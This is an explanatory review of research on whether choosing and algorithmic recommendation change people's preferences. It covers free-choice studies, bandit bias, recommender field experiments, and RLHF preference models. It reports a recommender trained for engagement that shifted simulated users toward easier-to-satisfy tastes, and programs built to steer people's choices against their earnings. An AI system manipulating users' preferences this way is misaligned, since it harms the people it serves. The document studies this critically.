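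The 57% includes the swaps that people noticed, which avoids the selection problem in Brehm's study. Among unnoticed swaps the figure was 44%, but people with weak preferences may be worse at noticing swaps. The size of the effect is weaker evidence about choosing itself, since everyone had just argued aloud for the face they were holding. They may have persuaded themselves, or tried to repeat what they believed was their earlier answer.

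Izuma and Murayama describe a study in which Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that two holiday destinations would appear for a few thousandths of a second, but actually showed them meaningless strings of letters. People rated a destination higher after they thought they had picked it, but not after a computer picked it. The effect was small and was significant only in a one-tailed test.

### What remains after the correction

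Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that had corrected for the artefact in some way, with 2,191 participants in total, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*. The average effect ($d$) was 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and they found no evidence that publication bias explained it. Izuma and Murayama had earlier obtained 0.26 from only four corrected studies, and cited an estimate of 0.61 for studies without a correction. The artefact seems to have inflated the older results considerably, but choosing still appears to change preferences.

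An average like this depends on how well the individual studies removed the artefact. One method takes two equally rated items and pairs one with something better, so that people will probably reject it, and the other with something worse, so that people will probably choose it. Izuma and Murayama point out that dropping people who choose unexpectedly brings the selection problem back. But in the study they discuss, the effect remained significant when the researchers kept everyone and classified each item by its partner.

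Another test compares how well a choice agrees with the ratings made before and after it. If tastes are fixed and both sets of ratings have equally large errors, the agreement should be the same. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, cite an analysis of several earlier datasets in which the later ratings contained more information about the choice. This suggests a real change in preferences, although people may also rate more accurately the second time because they are used to the task.

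### An experiment with lotteries

In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) randomised first choices without deception and found no effect of choosing on preferences. They preregistered their main test and recruited 840 people in Britain, including a baseline group of 120 who had not seen the target lotteries before the final choices.

One target lottery had a 32% chance of paying £4.70 and paid £1.50 otherwise. Some people first compared it with a plainly worse lottery, such as one with the same prizes but a 27% chance of £4.70. Others compared it with a plainly better one. Anyone who wants more money will choose the target in the first case and reject it in the second, whatever their attitude to risk, so chance determined which people chose it. Everyone then chose between the target and a new lottery, such as one with a 38% chance of paying £3.70 and £1.70 otherwise.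 Each person made eight such pairs of choices, and the researchers paid out one choice at random.

The researchers excluded anyone who had picked a plainly worse lottery at least once, which left 586 people in the main analysis. People who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of 8 on average, compared with 6.02 for people who had earlier rejected them and a baseline average of 6.06. Including the excluded people did not change the conclusion.

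The study was large enough to have about a three-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, half the average in the meta-analysis. In four of the eight pairs, 86–98% of people picked the target, which left little room for an earlier choice to have an effect. But the other four pairs gave similar results: people picked the target about 60% of the time after an earlier choice and 58% after an earlier rejection.

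### Why both findings may hold

Choosing a 32% chance of a prize over a 27% chance of the same prize involves no sacrifice. According to dissonance theory, people change their ratings because they gave up something attractive, so this choice should not change their ratings. Similarly, Holden (2009), in *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, reported no change after choices between a more and a less attractive item, but perhaps some weak evidence of change when people found the two equally attractive. Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge that the effect of choices with trade-offs is still an open question.

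Hard choices may also change ratings because they make people think more about the options. In an example from Lee and Pezzulo, someone rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally high, mainly for their taste. When they have to choose between the two, they also consider health and pick the orange. Health is still on their mind when they rate the snacks again, so the orange scores higher. A choice between a good lottery and an obviously worse copy gives people nothing new to consider.

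The materials differ too. A lottery's prizes and probabilities are all on the screen, whereas people may be unsure how much they like a painting or a holiday destination and take their earlier choice as a clue. Lotteries were also resistant to influence in the studies of first prices. Most free-choice studies measure changes in ratings, which can shift slightly without altering any later choice.

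The lottery result therefore offers little reassurance about adaptive surveys, because Sawtooth's program and DOSE both repeatedly ask people to make the kind of close trade-off that the lottery experiment left out. The same doubt applies to a recommender whose readers choose between similar comic strips, and to a language model that can see its earlier answers.

A random bonus could extend the remedy to such choices. Suppose people choose between two paintings, A and B, that they like about equally, and a coin toss decides which one comes with an extra dollar. Most will take the painting with the bonus, but they still give up one they like. Later, everyone chooses between A and a new painting, with no bonus. The analyst should compare people according to which painting carried the bonus, because sorting them by which painting they took would bring back Brehm's problem. If people choose A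 more often when it had carried the bonus, fixed tastes cannot be the whole explanation. But the bonus itself might have made A seem more valuable, so another group should see the same bonuses without choosing.

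## A bandit algorithm that recommends comic strips

A bandit algorithm for comic strips shows a reader one strip, records a score, and uses the scores so far to pick the next strip. Averages of these scores can be wrong even if the reader's tastes never change.

Suppose a reader likes half the strips in a series, so each strip scores 1 or 0 with equal chance. The algorithm shows one strip and shows a second only if the first scored 1. Half the time, the first strip scores 0 and the average stays at 0. The other half of the time, the second strip brings the average to 1 or 0.5 with equal chance, for an expected value of 0.75. The expected average across both cases is therefore 0.375, although the true value is 0.5.

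Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this happens with many algorithms. Their proof assumes that a higher average so far never makes the algorithm less likely to pick an option, and that when the algorithm passes over an option, that option's scores don't affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, every option's expected average is at or below its true value, and the two are equal only if the option's scores don't influence how often the algorithm picks it.

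The bias arises because an option that does well early by luck is shown more often, which pulls its average back down, while one that does badly early gets few further showings that could raise its average. Thompson sampling and common upper confidence bound algorithms meet both conditions. Slivkins's example, which tried an option again only after two failures, did not meet the first condition and had an upward bias.

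The same process can look like boredom. In the example, every reader who saw two strips rated the first one 1, and their ratings of the second averaged 0.5. An analyst who followed only these readers might conclude that they were tiring of the series.

Pooling the scores helps if all readers have the same tastes. Out of 1,000 readers, 500 see one strip and give it 0, while the other 500 see two strips and give them 750 points in total, so the pooled average is 750 points from 1,500 showings, or 0.5. But if half the readers like every strip and the other half like none, the pooled average is 1,000 points from 1,500 showings, or 0.67, because the algorithm shows two strips to the readers who like them and one to the rest, which counts the first group's scores twice.

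### Weighting by the chance of being shown

If the algorithm picks strips partly at random, an analyst can correct the average by giving more weight to scores that were unlikely to enter the record. Suppose the algorithm shows the second strip with a probability of 90% after a 1 and 10% after a 0. The simple average is now 0.4 in expectation. The weighted estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{2}\left(Y_1 + \frac{K_2 Y_2}{p_2}\right),$$

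where $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the two scores, $p_2$ is the probability of showing the second strip, and $K_2$ is 1 if the algorithm showed it and 0 if not. The second score counts only a fraction $p_2$ of the time, but dividing by $p_2$ makes up for this exactly. Both terms in the bracket therefore average 0.5, and so does the estimate.

The correction makes individual estimates very noisy. A reader who scores the first strip 0 and then happens to see and like the second gets an estimate of $(0 + 10)/2 = 5$, even though the maximum score is 1. *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments* (Sengupta, Khamaru and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that reduces this noise by weighting only the difference between each score and a running average of earlier scores. If the running average is 0.5, the same reader's estimate falls to 2.75.

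Their theory requires the analyst to know every assignment probability, and each must stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1. The original rule fails because it never shows a second strip after a 0, and weighting cannot replace the missing scores. Upper confidence bound algorithms also fail because they pick the next option with certainty. An algorithm that picks one of five genres at random 10% of the time gives each genre at least a 2% chance, so weighting works, although some scores get a weight of 50.

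To calculate confidence intervals, Sengupta and colleagues also need a condition they call design stability. The strong form requires the probabilities to converge to a fixed number, while the weak form requires only that the averages of $1/p$ and $1/(1-p)$ converge. A bandit may violate both, for example by favouring politics after a lucky start in one run and family humour in another. The precision of the estimate then differs between runs, and the usual standard error may not describe it correctly in either. Sengupta and colleagues contrast their setting, which keeps a long-run balance between the options, with bandits that eventually commit to one.

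The most important assumption for measuring preferences is that the scores do not depend on the algorithm's earlier picks. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) likewise treats all potential scores as fixed, so only the assignments are random. For a single reader, this assumption allows tiredness that grows at a steady pace during the session, but not tiredness with political strips because the algorithm keeps showing them. Unlike likelihood-based estimation, weighting needs no model of the reader's tastes, but neither method removes carry-over that the analyst has ignored.

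### The same strips in two orders

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, tested whether such carry-over exists. They recruited people on Amazon's crowdworking site to read 50 comic strips and rate each from 1 to 9. The strips came from five series, each representing a genre: family, office, gags, conservative politics and liberal politics. The researchers chose comics because they are quick to read and most people have no strong feelings about them beforehand. Of the 360 people who finished, the researchers analysed the 316 who passed the attention checks.

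Some participants got their strips from a bandit algorithm and others picked genres themselves, but the key comparison was between two groups that saw fixed sequences. One group of 40 cycled through the genres one strip at a time, and another of 38 saw each genre in a block of ten. Strips within a genre always came in the same order, so both groups read the same 50 strips. If ratings depended only on the strip and the reader's fixed tastes, the two groups' average ratings should have been equal apart from chance.

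The table shows the average rating in rotation minus the average rating in blocks. Heavy readers are people who read comics daily.

| Genre | All readers | Heavy readers | Light readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gags | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Conservative politics | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Office | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.55 |
| Liberal politics | 0.57 | −0.66 | 1.48 |

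Liu and colleagues found significant differences for family strips and both political genres, and concluded that preferences can change in less than half an hour. They used a 10% significance level and corrected for running five tests. At the more usual 5% level, with the same correction, only the two political genres would remain significant.

Even those results are less certain than they look. Liu and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling individual ratings, which treats ten ratings from one person almost like ratings from ten people. Because some people rate everything highly, this makes the intervals too narrow. The significance test shuffled people rather than individual ratings between the groups, which should avoid the problem, yet its p-values closely match the narrow intervals.

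The totals suggest how much this could matter. The 95% intervals for the sum of a person's 50 ratings ran from 216 to 417 in the rotation group and from 201 to 427 in the block group. If these intervals describe the spread between people, people's average ratings had a standard deviation of about one point. The two groups' averages across all genres differed by 0.3 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

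The opposite signs for heavy and light readers rest on even smaller groups, with only 17 heavy readers seeing the rotation and 16 seeing the blocks. If the 16 happened to rate more generously, every genre would show a negative difference even if the order had no effect. Both sequences began with the same strip, so any gap at that point must come from chance. Liu and colleagues report that the gap between the two groups of heavy readers stayed fairly stable throughout the session, as one would expect if the groups had differed from the start. Among light readers the gap grew over time, which is better evidence that the order affected their ratings.

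General tiredness is a poor explanation for the overall pattern. Suppose everyone's ratings fell steadily by one point during the session, whatever they read. The genre in the last block would then score about 0.37 points lower than in rotation, but the genre in the first block would score 0.37 points higher, and the differences would cancel out across the five genres. But in the experiment, all five differences were positive.

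### Ratings and tastes

Even a reliable difference in ratings might reflect what readers compare a strip with, rather than their taste. Someone who has just read nine political cartoons may rate the tenth against the other nine. If the strips were shown in rotation, the same person would compare it with a family strip and an office joke. They could enjoy the cartoon equally in both cases but rate it 5 in one and 6 in the other.

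To help distinguish the two, both groups could choose a genre from the same menu after the fiftieth strip and then read it. By then they would have read the same strips, and a difference in their choices could not come from using the rating scale differently. But the block group would have just finished ten strips of one genre, and might avoid that genre only for the next few minutes. Repeating the choice a day later would show whether the effect lasted.

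We also can't tell from the two sequences which ratings reflect the readers' original tastes. Blocks may make people bored with a genre, and rotation may make each genre look fresher than it would alone. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a fully random sequence as a baseline, but that sequence would influence readers too. Only a reader's first rating is unaffected by earlier strips, and one rating is weak evidence of a person's taste for a genre.

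Knowing that order matters may be enough for a recommender. In the experiment, the four bandit algorithms, which all assume fixed tastes, earned average totals between 308 and 324 points. The simple rotation averaged 317, higher than two of the algorithms. These differences are small compared with the variation between people, so they do not establish which method readers liked best.

### A model in which exposure wears off

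An algorithm can allow for changing tastes if it has a model of how they change. Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, give each option $i$ an original appeal $r_i$ and an end state $b_i$. The reader also has a current state $q_t$, which starts at 1 and which the algorithm cannot observe. The reader clicks on option $i$ with probability $q_t r_i$, and the state then moves part of the way towards $b_i$:

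$$q_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,q_t + \lambda b_i.$$

Suppose political cartoons have an original appeal of 0.6 and an end state of 0.5, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The probability that the reader clicks is 60% for the first cartoon, 54% for the second, and 49% for the third. It approaches 30% if the algorithm keeps showing political cartoons.

An analyst who saw only the 30% click rate could not tell whether the reader had tired of politics or had never liked it much. Khosravi and colleagues separate these explanations by resetting the state. Suppose family strips have an end state of 1. The algorithm shows family strips until the state is close to 1, then shows one political cartoon and records whether the reader clicks. The click rate over many repetitions gives the original appeal of 0.6. The algorithm then shows politics until the click rate settles at 30%, and dividing 0.3 by 0.6 gives the end state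 for politics, 0.5.

After a long run of politics strips has brought the state down to 0.5, the algorithm has to show 18 family strips to get it within 0.01 of 1. Resetting the state for one clean observation therefore takes more than a third of the comics session.

The method also works only if changes are reversible. If political cartoons permanently put a reader off politics, that reader cannot return to their original state. The model also assumes that one state applies to every genre, so too much politics makes family strips less appealing by the same percentage as political ones. The comics test could not confirm this, because its fixed sequences never returned to a genre after a long break.

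Even if the model is right, clicks reveal original appeal only up to a common scale. Another reader might arrive already tired, with a state that starts at 0.8 and ends at 0.4, and political cartoons might have an original appeal of 0.75 for them. This reader's click rate also starts at 60% (0.8 × 0.75) and ends at 30% (0.4 × 0.75). If all the other options change in the same proportions, no sequence of recommendations can distinguish the two readers. The analyst can learn that someone originally liked political cartoons 20% more than family strips, but not how much they liked either.

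The formula has some experimental support. Khosravi and colleagues took it from a 2015 study in which Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang showed random groups of Google users different mixes of adverts and tracked how often they clicked. The click rates changed quickly at first and then levelled off, as the formula predicts. But many other explanations would also fit this pattern, and clicking on adverts may have little in common with enjoying comics.

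### An urn that forgets its starting point

*Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) models a population with an urn. The share of red balls is the share of people who prefer political cartoons, and the rest prefer family strips. At each step a person arrives, and the recommender observes which type they are and shows them a strip. The urn then gains a ball for the type of strip shown if they like it, or for the other type if they dislike it. As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the shares less, so the population becomes harder to influence.

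Suppose the recommender always shows people their preferred type. Political types like their strips 90% of the time and family types like theirs 80% of the time. A political type then adds a ball of the opposite colour with probability $d_1 = 0.1$, and a family type does so with probability $d_2 = 0.2$. If the urn starts with $N_0$ balls and a political share of $z_0$, the expected share after $t$ steps is

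$$z_t = z^* + (z_0 - z^*)\left(1 + \frac{t}{N_0}\right)^{-(d_1+d_2)}, \qquad z^* = \frac{d_2}{d_1+d_2}.$$

Here $z^*$ is two thirds, whatever the starting share. Suppose two towns each start with 100 balls, one with a political share of 20% and the other with 80%. After 900 recommendations, the expected shares are 43% and 73%. After 99,900 they are 61% and 68%, and eventually both reach 67%. If everyone always liked their preferred type, $d_1$ and $d_2$ would be zero and the model would be Pólya's urn, in which the expected share never changes.

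In principle, an analyst could use the formula to calculate the original share from today's share. After 99,900 recommendations, though, an error of one percentage point in today's share becomes an error of eight points in the original. The analyst would also need to know the starting size of the urn, how often each type likes each strip, and what the recommender showed.

The model makes it easier to identify stable preferences by assuming that the recommender observes each person's type before choosing a strip, and that the chance of each type liking each strip never changes. Real recommenders can't observe people's tastes directly and have to infer them from clicks, so they still face the problem that the model was supposed to solve.

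*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) studies a recommender that has to learn users' tastes and is designed as if those tastes were fixed, when they actually drift towards whatever it recommends. Under certain conditions it still learns the population's preferences correctly. But those are the preferences people have after it has influenced them, so accurate predictions do not show that it has found their original tastes. How much the algorithm explores also affects where tastes end up, and algorithms that explore little can polarise users.

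### Comparison with a neutral recommender

People's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to a recommender, so comparing their tastes before and after they use it would not isolate its effect. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose comparing the tastes people develop under a recommender with those the same people would have developed under random recommendations. They call the changes under random recommendations "natural preference shifts".

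They represent a user's tastes at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$, and each item as a list $x_t$ of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the value of the item to the user. The distance between a recommender's effect and the natural shift is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{rec}} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}}\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user chose under the recommender. In words, $D$ measures how much more the user values those items with the tastes they developed than with the tastes they would have had otherwise. Suppose a reader ends up valuing a political cartoon at 7, but would have valued it at 2 after random recommendations. That cartoon adds 5 to the distance.

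Nobody can observe the same reader under both recommenders, so Carroll and colleagues estimate the tastes the reader would have had under the other one. They train a neural network on past menus and choices to predict each reader's current tastes, and use the logit formula to turn those tastes into a predicted choice. They then simulate the future by letting a different recommender pick the next menu, predicting the choice, adding both to the history, and repeating.

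The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose true tastes they knew. A recommender trained for long-term engagement achieved a total value of 7.49 when judged by the users' new tastes, but −1.09 when judged by the tastes they would have had under random recommendations. It had shifted users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. When the researchers penalised such shifts in training, the total value was 5.28 by the new tastes and 4.57 by the tastes under random recommendations.

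The neural network ranked the recommenders correctly but estimated the size of the effects less reliably. It estimated 2.05 where the actual value was −1.09, which would make the unpenalised recommender seem much less manipulative than it was. That may be good enough for choosing the safer of two recommenders, but not for measuring someone's original preferences.

The method needs records of full menus as well as clicks, because a click reveals a preference only relative to what else was available. The histories must be long enough to show tastes changing, and they should come from varied recommenders. If political readers have only seen political strips, the data won't show how their tastes would change after a month of family strips, and the network has to extrapolate. Showing some users random menus would supply the missing cases directly.

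The analyst must also know how tastes lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates held up fairly well with a somewhat incorrect choice model, and that a worse model also predicted new choices less accurately. But predictive accuracy cannot always identify the right model. In the earlier urn example, a model with changing tastes and a model with fixed differences between people can predict exactly the same choices.

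Random recommendations may also shift tastes toward whatever is most common on the site. If 80% of the strips are political, for example, most of the recommendations will be political too. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare a recommender with how tastes would develop if people could consider all the content for themselves, and they use random menus as an approximation. Their comparison measures the effect of using one recommender instead of another, and both may change people's original tastes.

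### Tests on real users

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment that comes close to this comparison. An Indian video and image platform similar to TikTok replaced personalised recommendations with random ones for 2 million users, while 6 million others kept the normal algorithm. The main analysis covers about 232,000 active users who read Hindi and focuses on "toxic" posts, many of which attacked India's Muslim minority.

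Over the first month, users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts and shared 20% fewer. But they became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, and spent 35% less time on the platform. Users who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment cut their usage the most. A later survey found no difference in political attitudes, and was precise enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points. Kalra concludes that people's prior tastes drive most of their behaviour.

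This is good evidence that removing personalisation doesn't quickly change people's political attitudes, but weaker evidence that the algorithm never influenced them. Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing by only 0.16%, but this figure comes from a model that assumes fixed preferences for content. Kalra notes that the random feeds alone did not vary enough to identify the influence of exposure. The average user had also joined the year before the experiment, so the algorithm may already have shaped their tastes.

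Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, show why the starting point matters. They paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks with either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Switching the algorithm on for people who had previously used the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions, but switching it off for people who had been using it had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with.

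This seems to be partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so it preserved some of the algorithm's influence. Researchers who only switched the algorithm off would have found no effect and might have concluded that attitudes were fixed. But the two groups had picked different feeds before the experiment, so some of the asymmetry could reflect differences between the people.

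Other experiments have changed recommendations in more specific ways. For *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022), Porcaro and Gómez sent 110 people electronic music daily for 12 weeks and found that varied recommendations could make them more open to a genre they had not particularly liked. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) moved hostile political posts up or down in people's own X feeds, which changed their feelings about political opponents. Both suggest that exposure can change attitudes, at least when it targets the attitude the researchers measure.

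*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a much larger experiment, which Netflix ran to check a model of how recommendations affect viewing. For five weeks, Netflix made certain categories more prominent for eight groups of about a million users each. More viewing of a category during those weeks would not show that people had come to like it more, because prominent titles are easier to find. To measure a change in taste, the researchers would have to give all the groups the same recommendations afterwards and see whether their choices still differed.

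Those later recommendations must not adapt to what people did during the experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform in which a temporary campaign to promote socially beneficial content had lasting effects on how people used the platform. The evidence suggests that the recommender had learned from their behaviour during the campaign and continued to show them different videos afterwards. People may therefore have kept behaving differently because of what they were shown, even if their tastes had not changed.

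A stronger test would start with new users, before any recommender has influenced them on that platform. The platform would randomly assign each user to personalised or random recommendations for a few months, then show everyone the same menus. Any lasting difference between the two groups' choices would come from the earlier recommendations. The platform would also have to follow up the people who left, since Kalra's results suggest that random recommendations drive away some users more than others.

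## Experiments built to steer choices on purpose

Recommenders are designed to serve people, and they influence people's choices as a side effect. Other researchers have built programs only to steer choices, and their experiments show how far these programs can shift choices between options with the same total reward.

### Rewards that people never see

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) had each person choose between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice, the person saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, a program decided whether each square would pay. The program had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 choices, and its goal was to make the person pick one square, the target, as often as possible. This reverses the usual bandit problem, because the person chooses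 between the options and the program controls the rewards.

The program can succeed because people see only the outcome of the square they pick. Suppose a shorter game has eight rounds and two rewards per square, and a player starts on the left and switches only after three failures in a row. To favour the left square, the program puts its rewards in rounds 1 and 4, and the right square's rewards in rounds 2 and 3. The player stays on the left through round 7, then tries the right in round 8 without reward. To favour the right square, the program gives the left square no rewards in the first three rounds, so the player switches. It then puts the right square's rewards in rounds 4 and 7, and the left square's in rounds 5 and 6, while the player is on the right. The same player picks left in seven of the eight rounds in the first game and three in the second.

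Real people are less predictable, so Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people who had played under ordinary reward schedules, so that it would imitate them. They then trained the steering program against this network, because training it against people would have taken far too long.

The finished program played against 157 people recruited online, who picked the target 70% of the time. Simulations show that it did this by rewarding the target often at the start. Once the player had settled on the target, the program used up the other square's rewards while the player wasn't choosing that square. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often again. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after one failure on the other square, so the program put a reward on the other square just after they left it.

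The method also worked in a game about trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could send some to a trustee. The trustee received three times the amount sent and decided how much to return. One program playing the trustee was designed to maximise its own earnings, and another to equalise the two players' earnings. The first repaid generously at the start and then cut its repayments. The second repaid more overall, and people sent it more as the game went on. An analyst who treated the amount sent as a fixed measure of trust would reach different conclusions about people depending on which program those people had played.

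### The choice engineering competition

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the game with the two squares and announced a competition to find the reward schedule that moved choices furthest. Choice engineering uses quantitative models to shape choices. Choice architecture, the older approach, relies on qualitative principles, such as the idea that first impressions matter.

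Before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein tested schedules on a simulated player that used Q-learning, a standard model. The player keeps a running estimate of how often each square gives a reward, adjusts it after each outcome, and tends to pick the square with the higher estimate. The table shows how often the player picked the target.

| Basis of the schedule | Fixed in advance | Adapted to the player's choices |
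| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct model of the player | 64% | 70% |
| A different learning model | 53% | 52% |
| Rule of thumb: target's rewards first, other square's last | 55% | – |

Adapting to the player helped only when the schedule used the right model. Dezfouli and colleagues found something similar when they trained a program against Q-learning players. It got those players to pick the target 73% of the time, but got the network that imitated people to pick it only 58% of the time. A program trained against that network got Q-learning players to pick the target only 55% of the time. So people don't seem to learn the way Q-learning assumes, which matters for anyone who wants to use such a model to correct for the steering.

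The competition tested the submitted schedules on 3,521 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning program, which used no fitted model of learning and relied on a hunch that people like regularity. At first it rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, so that players could discover a pattern and follow it as it changed. Trying the other square interrupted the pattern, and that square gave a reward only when the program was also rewarding the target, or near the end of the game.

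The 262 people who played against this program picked the target 69.8% of the time. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the team's account of the competition, the team's best fixed schedule reached about 64%, and the winning fixed schedule did not do significantly better. The steering also cost people money. They earned about 25 cents on average, no more than they would have by picking at random. Players who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 cents, compared with 24.6 cents for the rest.

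### Reading the choices as preferences

Fitting the logit formula to a 70% choice share gives a value difference of 0.85 in favour of the target. The 157 people in Dezfouli's experiment made 15,700 choices, so if an analyst treated these as independent, the standard error of the choice share would be only 0.4 percentage points. The estimate would look precise, but it would have had the opposite sign if the experiment had steered people toward the other option.

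Suppose the target is the left square for half the players and the right square for the other half. Overall, people will pick left about 50% of the time, but individuals will differ in how often they do, and the analyst may conclude that there are two groups with opposite tastes. If a coin toss determined each player's target, comparing the two halves would reveal the mistake, as with randomised first prices.

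The steered players were not necessarily irrational, since part of their preference for the target may reflect an accurate memory of what each square had paid. Each square carried 25 rewards, but players under the winning program found about three quarters of their rewards on the target. Average earnings were 25 cents, which implies roughly 19 rewards from 70 choices of the target (27%) and 6 or 7 from 30 choices of the other square (21%). The gap was probably larger for most of the game, because many of the other square's rewards came near the end.

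The value people put on a cent presumably stayed fixed, while their beliefs about where to find one changed. Choices alone can't separate the two, so it helps to ask people what they believe. *On the role of exploitation and exploration strategies* describes an experiment in which people saw one of two equally rewarding options more often and judged its winning rate to be about 7.5% higher. This suggests a mistaken belief about the option rather than a taste for it. If players in the steering game judged both squares to have the same winning rate but still kept picking the target, a mistaken belief could not explain their choices.

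### Can a model of learning undo the steering?

An analyst who has recorded the rewards as well as the choices can try to separate learning from preference. With Q-learning, the probability of picking the target is

$$P(\text{target}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta(E_1-E_2)+b)}},$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the player's current estimates of how often the target and the other square pay, $\beta$ is the influence of these estimates on choice, and $b$ is a lasting preference for the target square. After each choice, the estimate for the chosen square moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the outcome, which counts as 1 for a reward and 0 for none.

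Suppose a player has no lasting preference, so $b = 0$. If $\beta$ is 5 and the player has learned to expect a reward 25% of the time from the target and 8% of the time from the other square, the exponent is $5 \times 0.17 = 0.85$ and the player picks the target 70% of the time. An analyst who left out learning would attribute the whole 0.85 to $b$.

Fitting the full model should correct this if people learn the way the model describes. The steering program bases its decisions on recorded choices and rewards, so its rule drops out of the likelihood, as the design rule does in adaptive surveys. The analyst would again need the complete record, including the first few rounds.

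Steering can still make $b$ hard to estimate. If the program quickly creates a gap of 0.17 between the two estimates and keeps it there, a player with $\beta = 5$ and $b = 0$ will make the same choices as one with $\beta = 0$ and $b = 0.85$. The analyst can tell them apart only from periods when the gap changes, such as the start of the game. A neutral schedule, with more variation in what people experience, would usually give a better estimate of $b$ from the same number of choices.

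A more serious problem is that the model may be wrong. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that models based only on reward learning cannot fully explain their results, because people also seemed to value the pattern itself. They say they can't tell whether people liked being able to predict the rewards, enjoyed feeling in control, or wanted to avoid risk. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) also question models that keep only a running estimate for each option. In a large dataset of human choices, they found that successful models needed flexible memories that track the past in more detail.

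If the pattern adds 0.4 to the target's appeal and the fitted model has no term for patterns, much of that 0.4 will probably end up in $b$. An estimate of $b = 0.4$ would mean the player picks the target 60% of the time even when both squares seem equally rewarding. The analyst would report that the player has a lasting preference for the square, although the player only liked the pattern on it.

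A flexible neural network could learn patterns without a special term for them, but it has no separate number for preference. The analyst would have to infer preference from the network's predictions under a neutral schedule, which could be wrong. The network that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on ordinary games picked the target 76% of the time when steered, compared with 70% for people. This gap may have arisen because the people in the ordinary games differed from those who were steered, or because steering produced histories that were rare in the training data. A network trained only on steered games would have the same difficulty predicting choices in ordinary ones.

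Analysts could use simulated players to find out how serious these errors are. They would give each player a known $b$, let a program steer the player's choices, and check whether the fitted model recovered $b$. They should repeat the test with players who learn in ways the model does not allow for, since recovering $b$ from players who learn as the model assumes is weak evidence that it would work with real people.

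With real people, the program could change its target halfway through for a random half of the players. A lasting preference for one square would remain after the change, while the effects of rewards and patterns would gradually move to the other square. *Attractor Inversion* instead tries to detect steering by fitting very small neural networks to people's choices. It reports that steering changes the overall dynamics of people's decisions, such as where they settle when rewards stop. Detecting this change could warn an analyst not to trust the choice shares, but it would not reveal what people would have chosen without steering.

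### Changing people's answers to suit a model

Steering choices can also help measure preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs from an AI system, and a program fits a reward function that scores outputs to match their choices as closely as possible. The AI system then trains to produce high-scoring outputs.

The fitted scores depend on the assumption built into the program about how people compare things. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit the assumption, whereas researchers usually respond to a poor assumption by looking for a better one.

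Their participants compared short paths taken by a delivery van in a video game. Each move normally lost 1 point, each coin earned 1 point, and reaching the destination earned 50 points and ended the game. Because the researchers taught everyone these values beforehand, they knew which reward function a good method should recover.

Under the partial return model, people compare the total points earned along each path, $R_A$ and $R_B$. The probability of preferring path A follows the logit formula, with $R_A-R_B$ as the difference in value.

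Under the regret model, people care about how far each path falls short of the best possible play. When both paths start in the same place and moves have predictable results, this amounts to comparing $R + V$, where $V$ is the most the van could still earn after the path ends, so the difference in the logit formula is $(R_A+V_A)-(R_B+V_B)$.

Suppose path A picks up a coin on each of its three moves and scores 0 points in total, ending where the van can earn at most 40 more. Path B picks up no coins and scores −3, but ends where the van can earn at most 48 more. Path A is better by 3 points when judged by partial return, but path B is better by 5 when judged by regret.

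A person who thinks ahead will probably choose B. If the program assumes partial return, it can explain that choice only as an error or a sign that the person dislikes coins. After enough such choices, it could learn the wrong value for coins even though the person knows exactly what they are worth.

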